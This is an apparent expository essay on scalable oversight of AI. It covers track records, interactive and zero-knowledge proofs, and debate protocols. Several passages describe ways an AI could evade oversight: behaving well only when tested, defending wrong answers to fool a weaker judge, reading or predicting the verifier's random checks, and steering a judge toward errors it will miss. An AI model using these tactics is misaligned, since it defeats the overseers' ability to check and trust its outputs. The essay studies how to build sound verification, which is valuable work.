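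For rare or irreversible decisions, there may never be enough cases to establish a reliable record. Showing that a system makes a disastrous mistake less than once in a million decisions would take about three million decisions without such a mistake. A government choosing how to respond to a new kind of pandemic has no such record to consult, and it may not be able to undo a mistake.

A good record on one task can also mislead people about another. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was accurate, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. But a hospital that used these predictions to decide who needed intensive care might have denied it to the patients who needed it most.

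Some predictions cannot be checked directly before people have to act on them. Someone making plans in 2000 could not wait until 2130 to see whether Goldman's eclipse took place, but they could check the astronomer's forecasts for the next few years, because the astronomer uses the same method for both. It is much less clear that a system that correctly predicts a drug's effects over one year would also correctly predict its effects after 40 years.

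The calculation also fails if the system behaves differently when people test it. Cotra's Schemers would do excellent work until their trial period ended. A system that can detect a test and behaves well only then will pass all 3,000 cases, however badly it behaves in use. Shen points out that a model always gives the same output for the same input, if the input includes any random numbers it uses. But this helps only if the test inputs look the same as the real ones. A system might detect a test because the test patients have unusually complete records. Testers can try to remove such clues, but they cannot be sure they have found them all.

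### When everyone follows the best record

Huang's *Track Records* describes two familiar difficulties with using records to choose between experts. Laypeople can rarely see more than a fraction of what an expert has believed in the past, and they lack the knowledge to judge what they do see. People can run an AI system at will, which largely removes the first difficulty, but the second remains wherever laypeople never become able to check the answers.

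Huang then uses a simulation to show that records can mislead even without these difficulties. Simulated scientists try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, everyone tosses the coin once and can see how accurately everyone else has predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the scientists form their beliefs from their own tosses alone. In another, they also move their beliefs towards those of the scientists with the best records.

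The scientists who learned from the top performers were less accurate on average. The group also became much worse at recognising its most accurate members. Some scientists had good early records through luck, and others adopted their mistaken beliefs. Once everyone believed much the same thing, their predictions were too similar for the records to show who was best.

Records did identify the most accurate scientists when nobody followed anyone else, so the trouble came from acting on records too soon. When the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting each other, they became much more accurate. Having half of them choose advisers at random helped less. Huang warns that people often cannot wait, because good evidence is expensive and slow to collect. The model is also very simple, and Huang discusses a similar one by Bruner and Holman in which groups learned more slowly whom to trust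 and did well.

The simulation is about scientists, but a similar problem could arise if AI developers trained new models on the answers of whichever model had the best early results. The new models would tend to give the same answers as that model, including the wrong ones.

### When agreement counts as evidence

How much should a second model's agreement reassure an overseer? By Goldman's reasoning, that depends on how readily the second model would also agree with a mistake. Suppose half of all proposed doses are safe, and the first model approves 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. A dose that it approves has a 90% chance of being safe. These invented figures show what a second approval would add:

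| Second model | Agrees when the first rightly approves | Agrees when the first wrongly approves | Chance that the dose is safe if both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Similarly trained model | 95% | 60% | 93% |
| Independent model | 90% | 10% | 99% |

Like a follower of Goldman's guru, the copy adds no evidence. Even a follower who agreed with the guru only 40% of the time would add none if they were equally likely to agree whether the guru was right or wrong. Goldman also doubts that novices can assume experts are independent, because people in the same field often learn from the same sources.

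Copies of a model can give different answers if they use different random numbers, so disagreement among several copies can warn of a mistake that the model makes only occasionally. But comparing copies does not help with mistakes they all share, and models from different developers could also share mistakes if they learned from much the same data.

*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers may have chosen their guru well. If a thousand hospitals each tested several models and chose the same one, their agreement would be good evidence for it. Agreement among a thousand copies of the model would not be, because a copy does not choose its original. The hospitals' agreement would be much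 weaker evidence if most of them had followed the first few, which economists call an information cascade.

Durán and Formanek's robustness analysis relies on agreement between models that differ in structure. In their example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy predicted that infections would peak at nearly the same time. This makes it less likely that the predicted timing was just a product of either simulation's design. But both simulations started from the same conditions, so an error in those could have skewed both predictions.

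An overseer can estimate how independent two AI models are by testing them on questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistakes. On questions that nobody else can answer, the overseer cannot identify the mistakes, and can only guess whether the models share them as often as they do on the test questions.

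## The case that a claim can be checked without being understood

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a filled-in one takes a few minutes to check. Each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9, and the digits printed at the start must still be in place. The person checking needs no skill at sudoku, and it doesn't matter whether the solver reasoned, guessed or copied the answer.

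Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check in this way NP, even if the solutions are hard to find. Gradwohl, Naor and colleagues (2007) note in *Cryptographic and Physical Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems for Solutions of Sudoku Puzzles* that sudoku on a grid of any size is in NP. Most experts believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved this. If all of a superhuman system's answers were as easy to check as a filled-in sudoku, an overseer's ignorance would matter much less.

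### A test for multiplying matrices

Checking a sudoku means looking at the whole answer, but for some problems a small random check is nearly as good. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a check for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The entry in a given row and column of the product comes from multiplying that row of the first matrix by that column of the second, number by number, and adding up the results.

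Suppose matrix *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A system claims that their product is *C*, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry is wrong, because it should be 50. To test the claim, the checker tosses a coin for each column of *C* and writes down a 0 or a 1, which gives a short random list *t*. The checker multiplies *B* by *t*, then multiplies *A* by the result, and separately multiplies *C* by *t*. If *C* really is the product, the two final results must match. There are four possible lists:

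| *t* | *A* × (*B* × *t*) | *C* × *t* | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Half of the lists expose the error, and at least half always will, whatever the size of the matrices and however many entries are wrong. For any wrong entry, the possible lists form pairs that differ only in the digit for that entry's column. Changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in the entry's row, so the gap cannot be zero for both lists. At least one list in every pair therefore exposes the error.

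A wrong matrix product has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one test, and less than a 1 in a million chance of passing 20 tests with fresh coin tosses for each. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 tests take at most 60 million. For two-by-two matrices, redoing the multiplication is quicker than running the tests.

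Theorists call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that tests it the verifier. They judge a test by two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier will probably accept it.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier will probably reject it, whatever the prover does.

Freivalds' test has perfect completeness, meaning that a correct product always passes. Its soundness depends on the prover committing to *C* before the verifier chooses *t* at random. A prover who knew that *t* would be (1, 0) could fill the second column of *C* with wrong numbers and still pass.

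Soundness limits how often wrong answers look good, which the explanation standard does not do. In the earlier example, 60% of a system's answers were right, and the system was so persuasive that a better explanation raised the chance of a right answer only to 61%. If the overseer could instead apply six tests as strong as Freivalds', at most 1 in 64 wrong answers would pass, however persuasive the system was, and an answer that passed would have about a 99% chance of being right.

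### What questioning adds

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff turned this kind of testing into a general theory in a paper first presented in 1985. The full version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), defines an interactive proof as an exchange between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with little time. The verifier can toss coins, keep the results secret and ask questions, and it accepts a very small chance of being fooled. It does not need to know how the prover works and, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses.

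Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains an interactive proof devised by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in which the wizard Merlin is the prover and King Arthur is the verifier. Merlin shows Arthur two networks, each with about 10,000 points joined by lines, and claims that they are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the points in one would turn it into the other. Arthur cannot try every rearrangement, because a list of them would not fit in the observable universe.

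Instead, Arthur secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its points at random and asks Merlin which network it came from. If the networks are different, Merlin can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled network could equally well have come from either, and Merlin can only guess, however powerful he is. He has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing correctly once, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so ten times in a row.

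Arthur's confidence rests partly on the physical assumption that Merlin cannot see into his study. Aaronson points out that a Merlin who could see in would answer every question correctly even if the networks were the same. An overseer faces a similar risk if an AI system can read or predict the random choices that decide which parts of its answer people will check.

The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir completed in the early 1990s, shows that the questioning in an interactive proof can establish any mathematical claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time. One example is the claim that a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A verifier who plays Hex badly, and could never work through all the possible games, could still become almost certain that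 the claim was true.

The theorem has two limits that matter for oversight. The prover may have to do more work than any real AI system could. The claim must also have an exact mathematical form, like a claim about a position in Hex, and most medical questions don't have one.

### Convinced, and none the wiser

An interactive proof can convince a verifier that a claim is true without helping the verifier understand why. Goldwasser and colleagues call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier learns essentially nothing from it except that the claim is true. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) calls this idea "seemingly paradoxical". For example, a prover can convince a verifier that a sudoku puzzle has a solution without revealing the solution.

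In *zero knowledge sudoku* (2006), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, Paula wants to convince Victor that a puzzle has a solution without giving away any of it. The procedure goes like this:

1. Paula solves the puzzle and makes up a random code that swaps the digits, so that every 1 becomes a 2, for example, and every 2 becomes an 8.
2. She writes the solution in this code and locks each of its 81 digits in a separate box.
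3. Victor chooses one of 28 things to see: any of the nine rows, nine columns or nine three-by-three boxes, or the squares whose digits the puzzle gave at the start.
4. Paula unlocks those boxes. If Victor chose a row, column or three-by-three box, he checks that it contains nine different digits. If he chose the starting squares, he checks that they show the original puzzle in a consistent code.

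If the puzzle has no solution, at least one of Victor's 28 choices will expose Paula. She could still go undetected 27 times out of 28, so they repeat the procedure with a new code each time. After 150 rounds, her chance of still being undetected is less than 0.5%.

Victor sees only nine different digits in a random order, or the puzzle he already had with its digits swapped. He could have written down either himself. Theorists use this idea to define zero knowledge. A proof reveals nothing if the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole conversation without the prover.

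Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every claim in NP, not just those about Sudoku, has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption is possible. Aaronson explains that this covers every mathematical theorem that has a conventional proof. A mathematician could therefore convince rivals that she had proved a famous conjecture while revealing nothing about her proof except roughly how long it could be.

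Zero-knowledge proofs show that an overseer can have excellent grounds for accepting a claim without any idea why it is true, so trust does not always require understanding. But unlike a doctor who can repeat a convincing argument to a colleague, Victor cannot convince his friends by showing them the record of his conversation with Paula, because he could have faked it. They would have to question Paula themselves.

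### When the checker makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to allow for real people, who, unlike Arthur and Victor, sometimes misread an answer. They work through the case of the conference organiser who spot-checks a language model's schedule.

Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement for a conflict-free schedule. Each session must take place when its speakers and room are available, and sessions that share a speaker or room cannot overlap. The organiser then picks a requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant records. Suppose Lee is scheduled to give a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and join a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser picks the requirement that these sessions do not overlap, the schedule fails regardless of the model's answer. The organiser can also ask the model to explain an entry, but the explanation does not count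 as evidence.

The method turns passed checks into a running score. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim fails at least whenever the person works correctly and the check catches the error, which has a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*). Its chance of passing is therefore at most

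1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1 / (1 − *c*(1 − *q*)). The organiser accepts the claim if the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first.

Suppose *δ* is 5%, so the organiser accepts a claim when its score reaches 20. A false claim's score rises if it passes a check and drops to zero if it fails. The multiplier is set so that the risk of failing offsets the gain from passing, which keeps the average score of false claims from rising above 1. If more than 5% of false claims reached 20, those alone would push the average above 1. The guarantee holds even if the model adapts its answers to the questions.

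The chance that an accepted claim is true depends partly on how often the system is right to begin with, so a score of 20 does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. If a system makes 1,000 claims and only ten are true, the organiser might accept about 50 of the 990 false claims, which would outnumber the true ones by five to one.

### Six checks or sixty-six

Some invented numbers show how much the kind of check matters. Suppose the person carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, an honest model gives an adequate answer 99% of the time, and the target for accepting false claims is 5%. The table compares Freivalds' test with random checks of a schedule that has 20 requirements and, when the claim is false, breaks only one of them.

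| | Freivalds' test | Random schedule checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a false claim passes a correct check (*q*) | 1/2 | 19/20 |
| Each pass multiplies the score by | 1.82 | 1.05 |
| Passes needed to reach 20 | 6 | 66 |
| Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim | 50% | 0.05% |

The last row is low because a true claim has to pass every check. In each round, the guarantee relies on the model answering adequately and the person making no mistake, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891. The probability of this happening six times in a row is 0.891⁶, or about 50%, and the probability of it happening 66 times in a row is 0.891⁶⁶, or about 0.05%. The real chance could be higher, because some mistakes would not make a true claim fail, but the organiser could not count on that.

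Greater reliability helps a lot. If the model and the person were each right 99.9% of the time, the schedule would need 59 passes, and a true claim would have at least an 89% chance of being accepted. A simple tool that shows the two session times side by side might therefore help the organiser more than a better explanation from the model.

Random sampling is also a poor method for such a short list. An organiser who went through all 20 requirements once would have a 90% chance of noticing a single conflict, with less than a third of the work. Sampling makes sense when the list is too long to check in full, but a longer list also makes each random check less likely to find a given conflict. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a ten-session conference has 100 requirements. With the same 90% reliability and 5% target, the organiser would need 332 passes. If four out of five questions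 followed up on the conversation instead of being chosen at random, the number would rise to 1,663.

Freivalds' test does so much better because even one wrong entry in a huge matrix affects at least half of the possible tests. A conflict in a schedule affects only one requirement, so the organiser has to happen to pick that one. Computer scientists have found a way to spread errors out in formal proofs too. Aaronson describes the PCP theorem, which shows that anyone with a proof in a standard formal language can convert it into a format that lets a verifier become confident of it after reading only 10 or 20 randomly chosen bits. Nobody has a similar conversion for a doctor's argument or a conference schedule written in ordinary language.

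Zhang and colleagues also ask when several small checks are better than one big one. They imagine a person with a calculator-like tool who must verify the product of two matrices with 20 rows and columns. The person can either do the whole multiplication or run five of Freivalds' tests with the same total effort. The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones:

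| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Whole multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five small tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small tests meet both targets. Four would accept too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones. But the result depends on an assumption about how much harder it is for a person to do the full multiplication without a slip. At half the assumed difficulty, the full multiplication meets both targets and does better on true claims than the five tests.

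### A verifier that judged the reasoning

No one has yet measured how reliably people carry out checks like these. Zhang and colleagues report simulations without human participants. A second language model acted as the verifier, in a set-up taken from *Trust but Verify* (2026). It was instructed to accept reasoning that was logically sound and consistent, reject reasoning with a flaw, or challenge the most suspicious step. It had no list of requirements to sample from and no known chance of catching an error, so it was in effect judging explanations.

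In one pairing, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged its reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the answers that were right at the start and 15% of those that were wrong, counting only cases in which Sonnet never changed its answer. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right.

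Another pairing did better on the same harder questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73% of the right answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 37% of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

They also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on each of the 198 science questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these defences, and 18 when they also told Sonnet that its judge was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing, although a difference that small could be chance. These rates are fairly low, but they apply only to two ways of deceiving one verifier, and soundness requires a limit that holds for every strategy a prover might use.

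### What a passed check leaves open

The guarantee is only as good as the checks, and someone has to supply them. For Freivalds' test, the chance of catching an error follows from algebra. For the schedule, it depends on having a complete list of requirements. A proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks formal proofs, should have close to zero chance of missing an invalid step. For a sepsis dose, nobody can list a set of simple checks that would catch every wrong dose.

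The figure for human reliability is also hard to justify, because it has to hold even if the system is trying to cause mistakes. A system could supply accurate records but arrange them so that a tired organiser misreads them. An average success rate from a study using records that weren't arranged to mislead would not rule this out.

Even a perfect check establishes only the exact claim the verifier tested. A schedule can pass a check for conflicts and still put the keynote at 6 a.m. or rely on records that are wrong about when Lee is free. Some questions, such as which speaker the audience would enjoy most, may have no fixed answer to check.

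The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If a system submitted 20 false schedules, each with an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the organiser would have a 64% chance of accepting at least one. An overseer who lets a system keep revising its answer until it passes needs a much lower chance of false acceptance on each attempt.

Passing also doesn't show that the system's explanation is good. Paula gives no explanation, yet Victor has good reason to believe her. A system could justify a correct matrix product with nonsense and still pass Freivalds' test every time. One that explains its calculation clearly and mostly accurately can still fail because of a single wrong entry.

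### Breaking a hard question into small ones

Defenders of this approach reply that many hard questions consist of small ones that people can check. Nobody can assess a 500-page report at a glance, but a reader can look up one of its references or redo one of its sums. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) develops a version of this idea for tasks that involve many human judgments, when people have time to make only a few of them.

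Suppose a system reads 50,000 patient reports and claims that most of them, 30,000, describe an improvement. It must first record its judgment of every report and publish a short digital fingerprint of the full record, which prevents it from changing any judgment later. A cryptographic proof then shows that the stated total follows from the recorded judgments. Finally, a person reads a few reports chosen at random and compares their own judgments with the system's.

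If the claim is false, at most 25,000 reports really describe an improvement, so the system must have misjudged at least 5,000, or 10% of the total. A person who reads 30 random reports then has at most a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing every mistake. The same calculation turns a run of successes into a limit on a system's failure rate, but here it applies to the parts of a single answer instead of to past answers. The person would still need to read only 30 reports if there were five million, because that number depends on the share of judgments that would have to be wrong.

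This works because the claim does not depend on any single report. Chen and colleagues call a task robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments change. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind can work for every task. If the result could depend on every judgment being right, the verifier would have to check them all.

Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to expect robustness, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn would not mean much. To make tasks more robust, they suggest rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. These methods protect against a careless judge, but not against every kind of error. The paper opens with the example of a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Asking five lawyers about each clause would make each verdict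 more reliable, but if only one clause in hundreds were disastrous, a random sample of clauses would probably still miss it.

There is also some evidence that people have trouble judging the pieces. Zhang and colleagues describe 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and combining them did not give a reliable verdict on the whole argument.

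The method of Chen and colleagues also requires someone to specify in advance how the small judgments combine into an answer. The paper leaves open whether a similar method could work for tasks that people do not know how to do. People can specify how to count patient reports, even if they have no time to read them all. To find the best dose of a vasopressor this way, they would first have to know which small questions determine it.

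## The case that an opposing system can make up for the judge's ignorance

A person who checks a few entries in a long list will probably miss a single mistake. A second AI system that had read the whole list could point to the mistake, and the person would then need to check only that entry. Advocates of debate want to use an opposing system this way, even on questions for which nobody can write a list of checks in advance.

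*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Developers train both systems to win, and one system's gain is the other's loss. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can see why it matters once Alice mentions it.

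The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose, and training should make both debaters honest. Goldman's novice also listens to two experts argue, but can only notice which one keeps answering. A debate judge only has to settle the last point on which the debaters disagree. In Goldman's terms, the debaters start with an esoteric statement and narrow their dispute until they disagree about an exoteric one.

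### Finding one wrong entry in a million

Suppose a ledger has 1,048,576 entries and Alice claims to know their total. Bob says that her total is wrong. The judge has no time to add up the ledger, so the debate goes like this:

1. Alice states a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total.
2. Bob picks the half whose subtotal he says is wrong.
3. Alice splits that half in two and states a subtotal for each part, and Bob picks again.
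4. After 20 halvings, only one entry is left. The judge looks it up and compares it with Alice's figure.

If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her first two subtotals must be wrong, because two correct subtotals would add up to the correct total. The same is true at every later step. An honest Bob can therefore always pick a half whose subtotal is wrong, and Alice's figure for the last entry will be wrong. If her total is right, she can give correct subtotals throughout, and the last entry will match whatever Bob picks. The honest debater wins in both cases, although the judge does only 20 additions and reads one entry. If Alice had only one entry wrong, a judge who checked an entry at random would have about a one in a million chance of finding it.

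Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers and prove that debate can in theory settle a much larger class of questions. A judge who hears one statement can settle any problem in NP, such as whether a sudoku has a solution. If a second system can reply, the judge can also settle whether there is a proposal that survives every objection. Each further statement lets the judge settle a more complicated kind of question.

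"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for any problem in the class PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if the debaters play optimally. A polynomial-time judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

Interactive proofs with a single prover can settle every problem in PSPACE, such as who can force a win in Hex. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this result fails in general if the task includes questions that only a human can answer, because nobody has a formula for human judgment. Two competing provers can overcome this limitation.

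The theorem about debate has demanding assumptions of its own:

- Both debaters play optimally. In general, this would take unlimited computing power, and developers would also have to find a training method that produces such play.
- The debaters are truly opposed. If both could gain from the same lie, neither would expose it.
- The judge follows the rules perfectly and gets the last step right. The judge in the theorem is an algorithm, not a person.
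- The question has an exact form, and every dispute about it ends in something that the judge can check. In the ledger debate, the judge must be able to see the real ledger.

Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy for these reasons. They also note that halving does not work well when chance is involved. In a simulation with random events, a dishonest debater could choose events that each look plausible on their own but together produce an extremely unlikely outcome.

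### When nobody can find the mistake

Bob can win the ledger debate because he can add up each half himself. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions under rules like these. The researchers solved several problems by changing the rules, but found no solution to one. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

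Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have factors other than 1 and itself, but the test does not reveal them. Suppose Alice claims it has no such factors. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains one. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to make progress on factoring the number to say which, and neither debater can do that.

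Bob can only guess which range contains a factor. If he picks one that doesn't, the rest of the debate is about a true claim, and Alice wins. Even in the ledger debate, a Bob who had to guess at all 20 halvings could have as little as a one in a million chance of reaching the incorrect entry, which is no better than checking one entry at random. RSA-2048 would need about 1,000 halvings, so repeating the debate would not help.

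The judge cannot just believe Bob when he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that was correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost any step is right when checked.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, since Bob could explain that Alice's claims are unusually hard to test. They found no such warning sign in the physics arguments. A dishonest debater can build such an argument by making a series of relevant claims, each of which would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. With enough of these claims, several are probably false but sound like the ones an honest debater would make.

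An honest expert may have good reason to reject a conclusion and still be unable to find the error in the argument for it. A doctor who has treated thousands of patients with sepsis might rightly be sure that a dose is too high, but not know which step is wrong in a 200-step argument for it, because she did not reach her own view through those steps. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident of far more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step.

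They conclude that a judge can trust two kinds of argument. The first kind is short enough for the debaters to search completely. The second is robust, like the count of patient reports, so even a random search would probably expose a false argument. Later researchers have designed debates for both.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras deal with arguments that the debaters can search completely. In their simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob has time to examine every step, so he can name one he says is wrong without guessing. The judge checks only that step.

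Doubly-efficient debate gets its name from limiting the work of both the honest debater and the judge. An honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem, and can still beat an opponent with unlimited power. If people always give the same verdict on the same step, the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

People often disagree, however, so in another version Alice predicts what share of people would accept each step. In one example, she reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She predicts that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, a group of people judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

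Because the judge has to allow for small errors in these predictions, a dishonest debater could spread a large error over many steps. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 independent steps are all correct, and each has a 99.9% chance of being correct. The chance that they all are is about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the debater claims 100% for every step, the conclusion looks certain, although each figure is wrong by only 0.1 percentage points.

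Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be stable. If no judgment's probability changes by more than *ε*, the probability of the final answer may change by at most

*K* × *ε*,

where *K* is a fixed number. In the example with 1,000 steps, *K* would be about 1,000. The number of human judgments grows with the square of *K*, so the method is useful only when *K* is small. Even then, it can be expensive. If *K* is 1, the sampling rule in the paper requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, although proofs of this kind seldom aim for the smallest possible number.

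The method also works only if Alice can write out the whole argument in a form people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in this form can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own computation is short. For example, a system that had written a large program would have to document how and why every part of it worked.

### Putting a probability on each part

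*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to having Alice split a claim into parts without writing everything out, but Bob now states how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick a part whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and a human judges the last one. Alice earns points only if she is right about the direction of the error, and she earns more for larger errors.

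Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts. Only one part is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, for which Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the mistake in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one percentage point. She earns very little, whereas in the ledger debate she would probably have won.

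She also earns points at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. If Bob's probabilities are good enough to stop her from earning much afterwards, her score depends mainly on how often her answers are right. Training her to score well should therefore make her answer correctly.

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose the claim depends on ten parts all being true, and they are. Bob can still give each part a 90% chance of being true, and Alice gains little by showing that one of them should have been 100%. But if the parts were independent, Bob's figures would imply only a 35% chance that the whole claim is true.

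Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with another stability condition. If each part's answer has a probability of at most *ε* of changing, the conclusion's probability of changing must be at most *ρ* × *ε*. For a claim that needs all ten parts, *ρ* is 10. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, *ρ* is about 4 regardless of the number of studies.

Only completeness depends on this condition. If an argument is unstable, the judge may reject a true claim, but soundness, the limit on accepting false ones, still holds. This asymmetry is sensible for an overseer who fears deception, but the condition excludes any argument in which every step matters. The researchers suggest that debaters could use proof assistants for the mathematical parts of a dispute and save this kind of debate for evidence that people have to weigh.

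The guarantee has three other weaknesses:

- It is an average over many questions, so the wrong side could still win on a particular one.
- Bob's strategy has to fit Alice's, so it works only once hers is fixed. Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg equilibrium.
- The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy that takes little more computing power than Alice's, but the procedure it uses to construct that strategy needs the true answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds something similar.

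Bob's work also grows very quickly with the number of parts in each split. One factor in the formula is about a billion for ten parts, so each split can have only a few parts. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected by changing the definition of stability.

### Letting the opponent pick at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler method for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of the parts, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, giving more weight to the parts that matter more, and the debate continues on that part.

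For example, suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption. If she is wrong, at most 49 of them really do. The more papers she says are on her side, the more she must have misjudged:

| Papers that Alice counts as support | Number she must have misjudged if she is wrong | Bob's chance of picking one of these |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At least 1 | At least 2% |
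| 66 | At least 17 | At least 26% |
| 90 | At least 41 | At least 46% |

If the rules cap *ρ* at 4, Alice must offer an argument that gives Bob at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false part whenever her claim is false. The argument with 50 papers breaks this rule, so she loses even if all 50 support her.

The parts may themselves need splitting. With three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance (1/4³) of ending on a false claim that the judge can check. The debaters would need to repeat the debate 191 times to have a 95% chance of exposing a false claim. That is a lot of debates, but it is far fewer than the roughly 970,000 lowest-level claims the full argument would contain if each claim had 99 parts.

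Unlike the 2025 guarantee, this one holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. However, the debate may need many repetitions. It still excludes delicate arguments, and everyone must agree in advance on how the parts combine into a conclusion.

Bob needs only to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on the papers, not whether any of them is right. His job is close to that of the person who reads 30 random patient reports in the method of Chen and colleagues, and the protection comes mostly from forcing Alice to give a robust argument. Bob had a much larger role in the ledger debate, where he used his own knowledge to find the error.

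Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in this setting. If the only way to use human judgment is to ask for verdicts, the number of verdicts needed to check such an argument, including those Bob works out for himself, must grow at the same rate as in their method. They leave open whether another kind of debate could make better use of an opponent who can solve the same problems as Alice.

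### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

These guarantees assume that the judge's final verdicts are right, or at least vary randomly around a fixed standard. Suppose the ledger contains a smudged 7 that any judge would read as a 1. Alice can then understate the total by 6. Bob leads the judge to the smudged entry, the judge reads a 1, and Alice wins. An honest mistake would probably have nothing to do with the smudge, but Alice can put her lie exactly where the judge will miss it. A panel of judges would not help if they all misread the figure.

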